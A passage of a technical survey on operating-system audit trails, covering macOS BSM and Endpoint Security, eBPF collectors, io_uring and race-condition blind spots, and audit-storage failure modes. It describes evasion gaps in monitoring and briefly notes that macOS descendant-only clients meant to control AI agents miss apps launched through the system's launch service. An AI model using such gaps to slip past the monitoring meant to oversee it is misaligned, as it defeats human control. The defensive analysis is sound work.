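Privileged programs can also build records from these tokens and add them to the trail. Login software does this because a login reaches the kernel only as separate system calls. Watson's FreeBSD manual page *audit.4* warns that the kernel does not fully validate records submitted this way, so the trail depends on those programs being correct.

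### OpenBSM and the audit pipe

Apple needed an audit system to get Mac OS X certified against CAPP, and it used Sun's record format. According to the manual page *auditpipe(4)*, McAfee Research wrote the implementation under contract to Apple in 2004. The TrustedBSD Project, which developed security features for FreeBSD, then adopted the code as the basis of OpenBSM. FreeBSD has supported kernel auditing since version 6.2. Because of the shared format, much of the same analysis software could work with trails from Solaris, Macs and FreeBSD.

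The known problems listed in Apple's *audit(4)* manual page include system calls that produce no audit record or a record that omits some arguments.

The stored trail was also awkward to use for detecting intrusions as they happened. The background program auditd controls the current file and can switch to a new one without notifying programs that are reading the old one. Robert Watson designed the audit pipe to solve this. A program opens the special file `/dev/auditpipe` and receives a live copy of the records. Each program has its own queue, so several can read at once without taking records from each other.

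A program reading `/dev/auditpipe` can receive the same events as the main audit trail or set its own event classes and user masks. An intrusion detector could therefore watch every failed read while the site stored only logins. The local administrator decides who may open the device by setting its permissions.

The pipe is less reliable than the trail. When a reader falls behind and its queue fills, the kernel drops new records. It also drops any record too big for the buffer the reader provides. A site that needs evidence should therefore store the trail even if it also uses the pipe.

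### When Apple deprecated and disabled the audit trail

Apple introduced Endpoint Security in macOS 10.15 in 2019. In the developer talk *Build an Endpoint Security app* (2020), it announced that it was deprecating both the audit trail files and the audit pipe. A deprecated feature still works, but its maker advises against relying on it. According to Apple's *audit_control(5)*, Apple deprecated the audit system in macOS 11.0, disabled it in macOS 14.0 in 2023, and will remove it in a future version.

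Some users learned that macOS 14 had turned off BSM auditing when their commands stopped working. In *BSM audit can't work in macOS 14 Sonoma beta*, a developer asked whether this was a bug, and an Apple support engineer answered that it was expected. An administrator can still turn auditing back on by copying an example configuration file into place, enabling the auditd service and restarting the Mac.

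### How Endpoint Security handles an event

A program that uses Endpoint Security, called a client, subscribes to chosen types of event. When one occurs, the kernel holds or reports the operation and puts a message in the client's queue. The message describes the event and the process responsible, including the process's user, program file and code signature.

A notify event reports an operation without delaying it, so the operation may be over before the client reads the message. An authorise event pauses the operation in the kernel until the client allows or denies it. If several clients respond, the strictest answer applies. When a program opens a file, a client can also allow reading but deny writing. A company could use a suitable client to stop rortiz's program from opening the salary file even if the file's permissions allowed it.

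A slow client could freeze the Mac while the kernel holds an operation, so each authorise message has its own deadline. In the 2020 design, if a client missed the deadline, macOS allowed the operation and terminated the client. According to Apple's *deadline*, a client that repeatedly misses deadlines may also be unable to reconnect. In *Endpoint Security Framework deadline*, one developer recalled that whenever macOS terminated the client for answering late, it did so after about five to seven seconds, whatever deadlines the messages gave.

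Allowing the operation keeps the Mac usable, but an attacker who can overload the client may get an action through unchecked. In macOS 27, Apple added a setting, described in *es_set_deadline_miss_mode(_:_:)*, that lets a client have macOS deny an operation when the client misses the deadline or the operation's message does not fit in the client's queue. By default, macOS still allows such operations and terminates clients that miss deadlines.

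### How sequence numbers reveal lost events

Notify messages can also be lost when a client's queue is full. To make this detectable, each message has a sequence number that counts events of its type for that client, and another that counts all the client's events. Docs.rs' *Struct Message*, the documentation for a third-party programming library, dates these to macOS 10.15.4 and macOS 11 respectively. Suppose a client receives these three messages:

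| Event | Number for this type | Number for all types |
|---|---|---|
| File open | 41 | 100 |
| Program start | 7 | 101 |
| File open | 43 | 104 |

The last column shows that two messages, 102 and 103, are missing. One was file-open message 42. The other was of a different type, which the client will identify when it next receives a message of that type and sees a gap in that type's numbering.

The client cannot recover the contents of lost messages, and it cannot detect a gap until a later message arrives. If the last event before an investigation is lost, the sequence numbers therefore look complete. In December 2026, a developer on Apple's *Endpoint Security* forum asked whether a new function that waits for the queue to empty could rule this out. An investigator working weeks later can check for gaps only if the client saved the sequence numbers with the events.

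Clients can reduce losses by muting events from processes or files they don't need to monitor. In 2022, Apple let clients invert the muting and receive events only for chosen paths (*What's new in Endpoint Security*). A client can therefore select events by file, which a BSM mask cannot do.

### Apple's permission

An Endpoint Security client normally has to run as root, and the user or the company managing the Mac has to give it Full Disk Access. It also needs an entitlement, a permission that Apple grants to a developer's team. In *Endpoint Security entitlement for open-source behavioral monitoring tool*, sivan-rnd asked about the chances of approval, and an Apple engineer pointed out that anyone else who built a product from the open-source code would have to apply too. Developers can test without the entitlement by turning off System Integrity Protection, which guards macOS against tampering,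 but the engineer warned against doing this on a Mac they care about.

macOS 27 relaxed some of these conditions for a client that monitors only itself and the processes descended from it. Apple's *es_new_descendants_client(_:_:)* drops the need for root and for the user's privacy approval but keeps the entitlement. Apple's engineers, answering questions in *New EndpointSecurity helper functions*, expected developers to use it mainly to control AI agents, and let these clients extend their deadlines so that a person has time to approve an action. The limit to descendants leaves a gap, because an app that the system's launch service opens at a program's request is not that program's descendant.

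### The two systems compared

| | OpenBSM on the Mac | Endpoint Security |
|---|---|---|
| Who may read events | Root, and anyone to whom the administrator gives access | Programs with Apple's entitlement, normally running as root with Full Disk Access |
| Can it block an action? | No | Yes, for authorise events |
| What it stores by default | A trail in `/var/audit` when auditing is on; off by default since macOS 14 | Nothing; the client has to save events |
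| Who controls the interface | Sun defined the format, and the OpenBSM code is open source | Apple |

### The case for the change

Apple's main argument was that security products should no longer need kernel extensions, third-party code that runs inside the kernel. These extensions were hard to maintain, and even a small bug in one could crash the whole Mac. This is a good reason to replace the other interfaces that Endpoint Security superseded, but a weak reason to drop BSM, because programs that read the audit pipe already ran outside the kernel.

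The stronger arguments for Endpoint Security are that BSM could not stop an attack and that its subject token identified the responsible process but not who had signed its code. Apple also protects clients installed as system extensions, so even root cannot unload them. These clients can start before any other third-party program runs, which gives malware less opportunity to act unobserved. Endpoint Security is clearly the better interface for a company selling antivirus software.

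### The complaints

People outside those companies have had more trouble. *Requesting Entitlements, Still Broken*, a blog post that gathered complaints in 2020 and 2021, quotes the researcher Csaba Fitzl, who had planned to release a free security tool. Ten months after applying, Fitzl still could not use the entitlement and had lost interest in developing the tool. A company reported on Apple's developer forum that it had received permission to develop a tool for its own Macs but not to distribute it to them. In December 2026, another developer on the forum had been waiting 62 days. These are self-selected cases, and Apple does not appear to publish approval rates or typical waiting times.

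Endpoint Security also omitted some events that BSM recorded. Denis, a user of the monitoring tool osquery, found that its table of network connections was empty on macOS 14 because the data had come from BSM. Others in the discussion confirmed that Endpoint Security offered no replacement for it. Apple's engineers direct developers to a separate framework for network software. Phorion's *Reverse Engineering macOS 26.4's Undocumented Socket Bind Events* describes network events that Apple later added to Endpoint Security without documenting them. Developers who use these events have no assurance that they will stay the same.

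Ennetix objected that BSM records the outcome of a system call, including failures, while Endpoint Security acts before the call finishes. US government standards often require records of failed attempts. The objection overlooks notify events, but it is still reasonable because, according to the 2020 talk, the result in a notify message is Endpoint Security's own decision to allow or deny. Error 13 in the BSM record, by contrast, shows that the file's permissions stopped rortiz.

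The other loss is storage, since macOS does not save Endpoint Security events on its own. Tenable's *3.1 Ensure Security Auditing Is Enabled*, which reproduces an industry security benchmark, calls auditd the only collector of this kind included in macOS. Apple also includes a command, eslogger, which prints Endpoint Security's notify events and already has the entitlement. But an administrator has to start it and save its output, and Apple warns that the output format may change and that applications should not rely on it.

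BSM was still in macOS 26, released in 2025, although Ennetix had predicted in early 2024 that it would be gone by the end of that year. *APPL-26-001003*, part of the US defence guide for securing macOS 26, requires administrators to turn auditd on.

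## Collecting audit events with eBPF

Linux tools can also use eBPF (extended Berkeley Packet Filter) to record kernel events without the kernel's audit code. eBPF began as a way to filter network packets and now lets a privileged user run small programs at many points inside the kernel. Before running a program, the kernel checks that it cannot crash or hang the machine. An eBPF collector runs on a standard kernel, whereas SUSE had to modify its kernel to add LAuS. Anyone with root privileges can load the collector, without needing an equivalent of Apple's entitlement.

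### From source code to a stored record

Suppose an administrator wants to record every attempt to open a file, including rortiz's attempt to read the salary file.

1. A developer writes an eBPF program in a restricted form of C, and a compiler translates it into instructions for a simple virtual machine.
2. A privileged process passes these instructions to the kernel. A component called the verifier analyses them and rejects any program that might access memory improperly or fail to finish.
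3. The kernel translates the accepted program into the processor's own instructions and attaches it to a hook, a point in the kernel where such programs can run. Here the hook is the start of the system call that opens files.
4. When rortiz runs `cat /payroll/salaries`, the kernel reaches the hook and runs the program, which collects the time, process, user and file name.
5. The program puts a record in a ring buffer, an area of memory that it shares with software outside the kernel.
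6. An ordinary process, usually called the agent, reads the record and stores it or sends it to another machine.

The verifier limits what a collector can record. *eAudit* (Sekar, Kimm and Aich, 2024) describes a collector that records at most 32 arguments when a program starts, because the verifier rejected code that recorded more. An attacker who knew this could hide a revealing argument after 32 harmless ones.

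According to the Linux kernel documentation's *BPF ring buffer* page, all processors can share one ring buffer. Each eBPF program reserves space, writes its record and commits it, and the agent receives records in the order their space was reserved. The older design gave each processor its own buffer, so an agent could receive a process's exit record before its start record. If the shared buffer is full, the reservation fails immediately and the system call continues, but the program has nowhere to put its record.

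### Choosing where to attach

The choice of hook determines which events a collector can record and how often its developers have to update it. Houssel, Levillain and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance*, compared the main types:

| Hook | What a program there can record | Stability between kernel versions |
|---|---|---|
| System-call tracepoint | The arguments at the start of a call and the result at the end | High |
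| Kernel function | Calls to almost any function inside the kernel, with their arguments and results | Lower, because developers change internal functions |
| Security-module hook | Operations that reach the checks used by modules such as SELinux | Higher than for kernel functions |

To record rortiz's refused attempt with tracepoints, a collector needs two programs. One runs at the start of the call and reads the file name, and the other runs at the end and reads error 13. The first program reads the name from the process's memory, so, as with LAuS, another thread may change the name before the kernel uses it.

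An eBPF program can attach to a kernel function through a kprobe, which interrupts the processor when it reaches the function, or through the newer fentry method, which changes the function's opening instructions to call the program directly. Both give access to internal details that no tracepoint covers. However, the documentation for Tetragon, an eBPF security tool, warns that kernel functions may change between kernel versions.

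At a security-module hook, the kernel has already copied the arguments into its own memory, so the process can no longer change them. A single program there can also obtain the details of an operation and the access decision. Houssel and colleagues recorded file creation at this point and found that a security-module program added 7.3 per cent to processor time. Fentry and kprobe programs, which had to run at the start and end of the check, added 10.0 and 13.0 per cent.

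They therefore recommend security-module hooks, but for building provenance graphs rather than for auditing. These graphs show how processes and files have affected one another and should contain only operations that succeeded. An audit trail also has to include failures. Linux checks a file's ordinary permissions before it consults security modules, so if those permissions stopped rortiz from opening the salary file, a program at the security-module hook for opening files would not run.

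These hooks may also miss some operations that succeed. Houssel and colleagues cite an analysis of Linux 4.3 that found that hooks were missing for some ways of moving data, including pipes between processes. Later kernels added some of the missing hooks. When Sekar and colleagues built eAudit, using these hooks on Ubuntu also required rebuilding the kernel with non-default options, so they used only tracepoints.

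### Falco and Tetragon

Falco and Tetragon are widely used open-source tools that collect events with eBPF and differ mainly in where they filter them. Falco attaches to tracepoints and sends the system calls it monitors to its agent, which compares them with rules and raises alerts. Its developers do most of the filtering outside the kernel because filtering inside it can slow the monitored application. The kernel program also has only the raw arguments of one call and can't easily relate them to earlier events.

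Tetragon filters events inside the kernel and passes on only those that match a policy. An administrator writes the policy, which names a hook and sets conditions, such as a particular file or program. A policy for the salary file could therefore spare the agent from processing unrelated file openings. Tetragon's *Tracing Policy* page says that administrators can load and unload policies while the tool is running. A policy can also specify an action to take when an event matches, so Tetragon can enforce rules as well as record events.

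Both tools can identify the container an event came from, which the standard Linux audit record does not do. According to Di Pierro's *Introducing Falco 0.41.0*, Falco now listens for a signal that the container engine sends when it creates a container. The signal arrives before the container's first process starts, so Falco has time to obtain the container's details and add them to that process's events. Tetragon's *Concepts* page describes events that include identity information from Kubernetes, software that manages containers across many machines. If twenty containers each have a `/payroll/salaries`, an investigator can use these details to tell which container an event came from.

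The kernel can identify a container's control group, a set of processes the kernel manages together, but the container's name comes from the engine or Kubernetes. The name, like the container numbers in Briggs's proposal, is only as reliable as the software that supplies it.

Control groups can also reduce the overhead of monitoring one container. Since Linux 6.0, an administrator can attach a security-module program to a single control group, so it doesn't run for other containers. In Houssel and colleagues' test of process creation, this added 0.45 per cent to processor time, compared with 1.66 per cent for collecting events from both containers on the machine and then discarding the irrelevant ones.

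According to Falco's documentation, users have reported that rates above about 3,000 events per second per processor can be difficult to handle, and the developers suggest accepting the loss of 1 to 2 per cent of events on the busiest servers. That may be reasonable for a tool that looks for signs of an attack, since many attacks produce several suspicious events. But it is a serious weakness in an audit trail, because any missing record could be the one that shows the salary file being opened. At 3,000 events per second, a 1 per cent loss is about 2.6 million missing records per processor per day.

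### How eAudit reduces losses

Sekar and colleagues designed eAudit to record about 80 kinds of system call, including every read and write, without losing any records. They shrank the records by using one byte for the event type and short codes for common values. In a simulated mail server test, eAudit's records averaged 17 bytes, compared with 850 for auditd.

They also changed how records reach the agent. Adding a record to the shared ring buffer takes time because processors compete for access to it, and waking the agent takes longer still. In eAudit, each processor first collects records in a small private cache, then moves them to the ring buffer as one message. If each message contains p records and eAudit wakes the agent after every w messages, the average buffering cost per record is:

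O = (t_q + t_s / w) / p

Here t_q is the time to add a message to the ring buffer and t_s is the time to wake the agent. On a 12-core machine these were about 0.8 and 2.9 microseconds, so handling every record separately would take 3.7 microseconds per system call. eAudit's default settings, p = 100 and w = 8, reduce this to about 0.01 microseconds.

The drawback is that more records wait in memory, where an intruder who gains root privileges can destroy them. With N processors, the model puts the maximum at (N + w)p, or 2,000 records on this machine. Sekar and colleagues chose w by minimising the product of this number and the buffering cost, which gives:

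w = √(N t_s / t_q)

For this machine the result is between 6 and 7, but any value from 5 to 10 performs almost equally well. eAudit also immediately sends the agent records of especially important calls, such as those that start a program or change the user.

### Measurements against Linux audit

Sekar and colleagues ran seven benchmarks on up to 12 cores, and eAudit lost no events, even at about 17 million system calls per second. Later studies also found low losses, though not always zero:

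| Study | eAudit | Linux audit, or a system based on it |
|---|---|---|
| Sekar and colleagues, two single-threaded benchmarks | No loss; agent used 4–5% as much processor time as the benchmark | auditd: no loss, but programs ran about 5 to 8 times slower |
| Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, seven benchmarks with 16 threads | 0–4.9% of records lost | QuickLog2: 31–98% lost |
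| Mishra and Sekar, in *Sealing the Window*, three benchmarks on one to eight cores | Running time rose by less than 10% | auditd: running time rose by about 40% on one core and 350% on eight |
| Houssel and colleagues, network, file and process workloads | No loss; processor time rose by 5.9% for network and 12% for file activity | SPADE: 91–99% lost |

There is strong evidence that eAudit is faster than auditd under heavy recording. Sekar helped develop eAudit and took part in two of the studies, but Houssel and colleagues also found no loss. Zhao and colleagues measured less than 5 per cent loss for eAudit, even though they were presenting a competing eBPF system, Nitro, which adds cryptographic protection to its records.

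In Sekar and colleagues' test, auditd itself lost no records, apparently because it slowed programs until it could keep up, so the figures do not show that it normally loses most of its records. Some of the losses may have come from extra processing, since QuickLog2 adds cryptographic work to the kernel's audit code and SPADE turns audit records into a provenance graph. The tests recorded reads and writes continuously. A site that audits only logins and a few sensitive files would generate far fewer records and gain less from switching.

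Mishra and Sekar found that eAudit held records too long on quiet machines. Records were supposed to stay in a processor's cache for no more than 16 milliseconds, but a processor checked its cache only when it handled another system call, so an idle processor could hold them much longer. The average delay was close to 10 seconds, and some delays approached 100 seconds. Mishra and Sekar changed eAudit to let active processors empty the caches of idle ones, which brought the delay below 10 milliseconds.

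### Whether eBPF can replace kernel audit

eBPF is already the better choice on many systems for detecting attacks and monitoring containers. It has lower overhead at high event rates, can filter by container, and lets developers add events without waiting for a new kernel. However, an eBPF trail has weaknesses as evidence of who did what.

One issue is who controls the collector. By default, only a privileged user can load eBPF programs, but an intruder with the same privileges can unload them. The `auditctl -e 2` lock, which limits such attacks on Linux audit, does not cover eBPF programs. An intruder may also be able to change a collector's settings while leaving it running. Di Pierro reports that Falco moved its security-sensitive settings out of a memory area where changes by other privileged processes were hard to notice.

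No protection profile lists the events that an eBPF collector must be able to record, so its developer has to choose them. Houssel and colleagues found that none of the developers of provenance systems based on system calls had checked whether their selection was complete. Login software sends its own records to Linux audit, and a collector attached to system calls does not receive them. The test programs that Houssel and colleagues wrote recorded the current user ID but not the login user ID, so a command that rortiz ran through sudo would appear only as root's. A developer can add the login user ID, but eBPF does not require it.

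For such a collector to become part of the trusted computing base, its developers and the operating system's maker would have to meet several conditions:

- The system must load the collector before any user can run a program, and must protect its files from alteration.
- The kernel must refuse to detach the collector or change its settings without authorisation. The agent needs the same protection, because if someone stops it, the ring buffer fills and new records are lost.
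- The developers must define the events and fields, and evaluators must test them by triggering each event, as they do under NIAP's profile.
- The collector must report losses and have a defined response to a full buffer. A security-module program can deny an operation, so it could refuse to open the salary file when it has no room for the record. A tracepoint program cannot.

The eBPF system would also be part of the trusted computing base. *eBPF Security in the Wild* (2026) examines vulnerabilities from 2016 to 2025 in the verifier, the compiler that produces processor instructions, and the functions that eBPF programs call. A flaw in any of these could let a program do something the kernel should have prevented. The verifier checks only that a program is safe to run, so even a perfect one would accept a collector that skipped every tenth file opening.

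*Secure Namespaced Kernel Audit for Containers* (Lim, Stelea and colleagues, 2021) addressed part of this problem with saBPF, which records events at the kernel's security checks and lets each container have its own audit policy. But when Sekar and colleagues tested ProvBPF, a collector built on saBPF, it lost the records of about 98 per cent of the file creations and deletions in the mail-server benchmark before they reached storage.

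## Where a system-call record differs from what happened

An audit trail can mislead an investigator even if nobody has tampered with it. The recorder may read a file name just before the program changes it, or the name may later refer to a different file. Some operations never pass the point where the recorder is attached. Even a correct record covers only what a program asked the kernel to do, which may not show what the user was doing.

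### Arguments that change after the recorder reads them

A system call passes simple values, such as a process number, to the kernel in the processor's registers, so the recorder and the kernel use the same copy. Longer values, such as file names and network addresses, stay in the program's memory, and the call passes only their location. LAuS and the kernel read file names from that memory separately, so a name could change between the two reads and make the record wrong.

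Watson, in *Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers*, called this gap "time-of-audit-to-time-of-use". The paper studied wrappers, add-on modules that intercept system calls before and after the kernel handles them. A wrapper looks like Anderson's reference monitor, because it runs inside the kernel, sees every call and is fairly small. But it fetches long arguments separately from the kernel. Of the 23 Unix wrappers that came with one toolkit, 16 had at least one vulnerability, including several that let a program falsify its audit record. The safe ones included wrappers that used only the number of the system call or the kernel's own note of the user's privileges.

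A shorter gap did not prevent the attacks, which worked every time on two of the systems Watson tested, even though the gap was roughly ten times longer in one than in the other. Other repairs had side effects. For example, making the program's memory read-only during a call can break a legitimate program that keeps unrelated data in the same block. Watson concluded that security checks belong inside the kernel's own code, at the point where it uses the object.

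Linux audit follows the principle that the kernel should act on the same data it audits. Desnoyers (2008), in *System call audit*, asked on the kernel mailing list how it dealt with arguments that change during a call. The developer David Woodhouse replied that "auditing one thing and then acting on another would be simply broken" and that the kernel should copy the data into its own memory, audit that copy and then act on it.

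Starting a program is a special case because Linux audit reads the command line from ordinary program memory. Dileo (2021), in *Some Musings on Common (eBPF) Linux Tracing Bugs*, traced the kernel's steps and found that this is safe because the kernel first copies the arguments into the new program's memory, and the audit code reads them there before the new program can run. Dileo called the placement of these audit calls careful but fragile, since a change to the surrounding kernel code could make this read unsafe.

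An eBPF collector attached to the start of a system call has the same weakness as the wrappers. Dileo recommends attaching it at a later point, and the developers of Tracee, an eBPF security tool, did this for program starts. However, some calls lack a suitable internal function or hook.

### Names that do not identify the object

Once the kernel has copied a file name, the text of the copy stays the same, but the name can come to refer to a different file. In *TOCTTOU Vulnerabilities in UNIX-Style File Systems*, Wei and Pu (2005) identified 224 pairs of file operations in which a program could check a name with one call and reach a different file with the next. They found new such vulnerabilities in common programs, including the text editor vi. Two audit records with the same path may likewise refer to different files, if someone replaced the file in between.

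Other identifiers in a record are also less definite than they look:

| Identifier | How it can mislead | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Full path | A link can lead to a file stored elsewhere | The device and inode numbers of the file the kernel reached |
| Relative path | It may start from the working directory or from another directory the program opened earlier | The full path of the starting directory |
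| Inode number | After a deletion, the file system can give the number to a new file | Records of deletions and creations |
| File descriptor, the number a process uses for an open file | The process can copy it, or close the file and reuse the number | Records of all openings, copies and closings |
| Process number | The kernel reuses it after the process ends | The time the process started |

Suppose an administrator has created a link, `/reports/current`, to the salary file. When rortiz opens the link, the PATH record contains the name `/reports/current` and inode 52871. An investigator who searches the trail for `/payroll/salaries` will miss this record, but a search for the inode number will find it.

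Containers add another difficulty, because a process can have one process ID inside its container and a different one on the host. When a process inside a container creates another, the system call returns the ID that the new process has inside the container. Dileo found that Tracee had treated this as the process's ID on the host, so it failed to follow new processes in most containers. Its developers fixed the problem by recording both IDs.

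Recorders also differ in how they record a rename. *ProvMark* (Chan, Pasquier and colleagues, 2019) ran the same rename under three research systems that build provenance graphs. SPADE, which gets its data from Linux audit, linked the old name to the new one. OPUS, which intercepts calls to the standard C library, produced about a dozen linked items. CamFlow, which uses security-module hooks, attached the new name to the file, and its result did not include the old name. An investigator with only CamFlow's result would need earlier records to find the old name.

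### Operations that do not appear as ordinary calls

A program can change a file without making a system call for each change. It asks the kernel to map the file, which makes the contents appear as part of the program's memory. The program then changes that memory directly, and the kernel copies the changes to disk later. The trail can show that the program opened the file for writing and mapped it, but not what it changed or when. If the mapping was writable, the file may have changed at any time until the program removed the mapping or ended. Two programs that share memory can also exchange data with no record of each message.

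The io_uring interface caused a larger gap. Linux introduced it in 2019 to speed up programs that read and write a lot of data. A program places a batch of requests in a queue it shares with the kernel, which carries them out without a separate system call for each one. A request to open a file this way bypasses the ordinary system call for opening files, so a recorder attached to that call misses it.

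Moore (2021), in *audit, io_uring, io-wq*, closed much of this gap in Linux audit. The kernel may hand a queued request to a kernel worker thread, which previously had no audit context to store information about the operation. Moore's patch gives these threads a context and calls the audit code before and after each operation. It also adds a record type, URINGOP.

The patch lets kernel developers exempt operations from auditing, and includes a warning to take great care not to exempt any that matter for security. The exemptions were made for performance. When an earlier version was discussed, Moore (2021) suggested auditing only certain operations and leaving out the most frequent ones. According to trackr.live's *io_uring Reads Your Files and Opens Sockets Without Calling the Syscalls*, the audited operations include opening files and making network connections but not reading and writing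 data. A normal Linux file rule also records the opening of a file and not each later read, so this is a smaller loss than it may seem.

Two limitations matter more in practice. Ordinary system-call rules do not match io_uring operations, so administrators have to add rules to a separate list. They also need recent versions of the audit tools, to which Briggs added the necessary support. The sample URINGOP record in Moore's merged patch includes the user ID but no login user ID, program name or terminal. If rortiz had used sudo, such a record would identify the user only as root, and an investigator would have to use the process number to find rortiz's earlier records.

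Tools outside Linux audit also needed fixes. In 2025, researchers at the security company ARMO showed that several products that monitor system calls missed io_uring operations, according to InfoQ's *Linux Security Tools Bypassed by io_uring Rootkit Technique, ARMO Research Reveals* (2025). Sysdig, which created Falco, responded that detection of these operations was being added to Falco. Sites that don't need io_uring can disable it, and Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9 does so by default, according to trackr.live.

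### Testing what a recorder covers

Developers can find many coverage gaps by testing one operation at a time. Chan and colleagues' tool, ProvMark, compiles two almost identical programs for each system call, only one of which makes the call. It runs both several times under the recorder, discards details that vary between runs, such as times and process numbers, and compares the results. The recorder captured whatever appears only for the program that made the call, and if nothing is left, it missed the call.

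Chan and colleagues tested 22 families of common system calls, using each recorder's default settings. These are some of the results:

| Operation | SPADE | OPUS | CamFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file | Recorded | Missed | Recorded |
| Change a file's owner | Missed | Recorded | Recorded |
| Create a symbolic link | Recorded | Recorded | Missed |
| Create a pipe between processes | Missed | Recorded | Missed |
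| Copy data from one pipe to another | Missed | Missed | Recorded |

Many of these gaps came from the recorders' settings or design, not from the kernel. SPADE, for example, installed audit rules that reported only successful calls, so it would not have recorded rortiz's refused attempt. The tests also exposed a bug in SPADE. Its optional filter for merging repeated reads and writes had no effect because two parts of the program used different names for the same property.

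The findings are more credible because the recorders' developers confirmed which results were correct. But the versions tested are now old, and the method only works for short programs that behave the same way each time. It cannot show that a recorder captures everything when many processes run at once.

### Which event came first

The timestamp in a Linux audit record is the time the system call began, but the kernel writes the record when the call ends. Suppose one process replaces the contents of the salary file in a call that lasts from 10:42:07.300 to 10:42:07.340. On another processor, a second process reads the file in a call that lasts from 10:42:07.310 to 10:42:07.320. The write has the earlier timestamp, but the read appears first in the log. Neither order shows whether the second process received the old salaries or the new ones, because that depends on when each call reached the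 data.

The order of audit records can also hide the link between a process and its parent. The system call vfork creates a process and suspends the parent until the new process ends or starts another program. Linux audit records a call when it returns, so the child's first records appear before the record of the vfork call that created it. Chan and colleagues found that SPADE, reading the records in that order, showed the child as unconnected to its parent. The kernel's records contain the parent's process number, so software that waited for the later record could restore the link.

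A similar problem affects tools that follow only selected processes. A new process can start running before the call that created it returns to the parent. A tool that starts following the child only after that return will almost always miss the child's first actions. To fix this, Dileo prefers to attach the tool to the kernel function that wakes the new process, so that the tool can detect the child before the child runs.

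A recorder can use the kernel's locks to establish the order of events that affect the same object, because a lock stops two operations from changing an object at the same time. Watson notes that the TrustedBSD MAC Framework, a security framework in FreeBSD and Mac OS X, requires the kernel to hold the relevant lock during a security check. If a recorder assigned a sequence number during that check, the numbers would match the order in which the operations took effect. They would not establish the order of events on different objects, or on different computers whose clocks disagree.

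### From system calls to what the user did

When a mail program sends a message, it writes data to a socket, its end of a network connection. The kernel may record a write of 4,096 bytes. Those bytes could be a whole email, part of a long one or a request to check for new mail, and the program has usually encrypted them. A successful result means only that the kernel accepted the data for sending, not that the mail server accepted a message or that anyone received it.

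Some records show even less. *All-Seeing Eye or Blind Man?* (Kennel, 2018) reproduces a record of a remote-login program changing a file attribute. Three of the four arguments are memory addresses, and the fourth is the length of the new value, 39 bytes, so the arguments do not show which attribute the program changed or its new value.

Kennel also ran simulated attacks against a Linux machine with three sets of audit rules: the default, one based on CAPP and one based on US defence requirements. None recorded any sign of a scan for weaknesses in a web application. The web server was receiving requests and returning pages as normal, and only the text of the requests was unusual.

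Another scan of the whole machine tried to log in and probed other network services. The audit trail recorded only the login attempts. Kennel warned that an investigator might conclude that someone was guessing passwords, when the attacker was looking for many kinds of weakness. The web server's own log contained the name of the scanning software.

The payroll program could cause a more serious mistake. Suppose the trail contains these records, all from the same process, and that 10.0.0.15 is the address of a computer used by the clerk mchen:

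| Time | Operation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10:42:07.310 | Accept a connection from 10.0.0.15 | Success |
| 10:42:07.318 | Open `/payroll/salaries` for reading | Success |
| 10:42:07.321 | Read from the salary file | 4,096 bytes |
| 10:42:07.325 | Write to the connection from 10.0.0.15 | 4,096 bytes |

In this example, mchen connected and asked for the holiday calendar, which the program already had in memory and could fetch without a system call. The program opened the salary file to prepare a report for another clerk, who had been connected since nine o'clock. The two sizes match only because the program reads and writes in blocks of 4,096 bytes. Someone reading the record would naturally but wrongly conclude that mchen had asked for salary data and received it.

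System-call records can accurately show that a process performed a read and a write, yet lead an analyst to infer wrongly that the write depended on the read. The analyst could use the program's own log to correct this mistake, unless an attacker had taken over the program.

### Checking the records against the program's execution

The strongest evidence that a recorder is accurate would be a proof that its records always match what the system did. Chan and colleagues pointed out that such a proof would probably need a complete formal model of Linux, which did not exist in 2019. A more practical approach is to compare the records with independent evidence of what one program did.

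Researchers had already partly solved the payroll problem by dividing a long-running program's records into units, ideally one for each request, so that the salary file would be linked to the clerk who had asked for the report. Their software found the boundaries between units by looking for expected patterns of system calls and log messages. Yagemann, Noureddine and colleagues showed in *Validating the Integrity of Audit Logs Against Execution Repartitioning Attacks* that an attacker who exploits a flaw in the program can make these patterns misleading, so that the records of a theft end up in an innocent visitor's unit. Protecting the stored trail does not help, because the deception happens before the system writes the records.

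Their system, MARSARA, checks the patterns with processor tracing, a hardware feature that records the path a program takes through its code. The kernel controls the trace, so an ordinary program cannot read or change it. The check has three stages:

1. Before the program goes into service, MARSARA analyses its code and some sample runs. It builds a map of the possible paths between system calls, log messages and important points in the code, and works out what each log message can look like.
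2. While the program runs, Linux audit records its system calls, a modified standard library forwards its log messages, and the processor records its path.
3. During an investigation, MARSARA compares the three. Each system call in the trace must match the next one in the audit trail, each log message must fit the place in the code that produced it, and the path must exist on the map. MARSARA ignores records that fail these checks when it decides where one unit ends and another begins.

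Yagemann and colleagues tested MARSARA on 14 programs, including the web server nginx and the database Redis. MARSARA kept the full chain of events in all the attacks they tried. In normal use, it wrongly rejected at most 2.82 per cent of a program's events, and less than 1 per cent for most programs. Such an error usually does little harm, because it leaves in place a link between two events that MARSARA could have removed. In a graph that should have 1,000 links, an investigator would have at most 28 extra ones to consider.

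MARSARA slowed programs by an average of 8.7 per cent compared with ordinary auditing. Storage could be a bigger obstacle, since the additional data for one small web server took up 33.7 megabytes, compared with 0.2 megabytes for the ordinary audit and program logs. Checking the server's 12.6 million events took about 22 seconds, which is reasonable for something an investigator does only once.

These results are good evidence that independent records can expose a subverted program, although the researchers designed both the attacks and the defence. The method needs sample runs that cover the program's normal behaviour, and assumes that the attacker does not control the kernel. For the payroll program, it could help an investigator link the salary file to the other clerk's request and the 4,096-byte write to mchen's. It would not show that those bytes were a holiday calendar, because the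 processor records the path through the code and not the data.

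## When audit records cannot be stored: halt, wait or drop

An operating system that produces accurate audit records may still be unable to store them, because the disk is full or because records arrive faster than it can write them out. The system then has to halt, make programs wait, or let them continue without a record.

### Five responses to a full trail

In its 1987 guide, the National Computer Security Center required a system to detect that its audit storage was full and take appropriate action. The guide gave five examples:

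1. Tell the operator, then stop the system until someone restarts it.
2. Put new records in temporary storage, with the same protection as the normal trail, and move them later.
3. Delay new actions or slow down current ones, so that nothing happens that needs a record.
4. Stop until administrators make more space.
5. Stop auditing, if the security administrator so decides.

The Center accepted stopping and restarting as valid but warned that it creates a "severe threat of denial-of-service attacks". Suppose a site records every file opening, and rortiz runs a program that opens one of their own files millions of times. Every opening is permitted, but the records fill the trail and the system stops for everyone. If the system instead keeps running without recording once the trail is full, rortiz can fill it and then use sudo to read the salary file without leaving a record.

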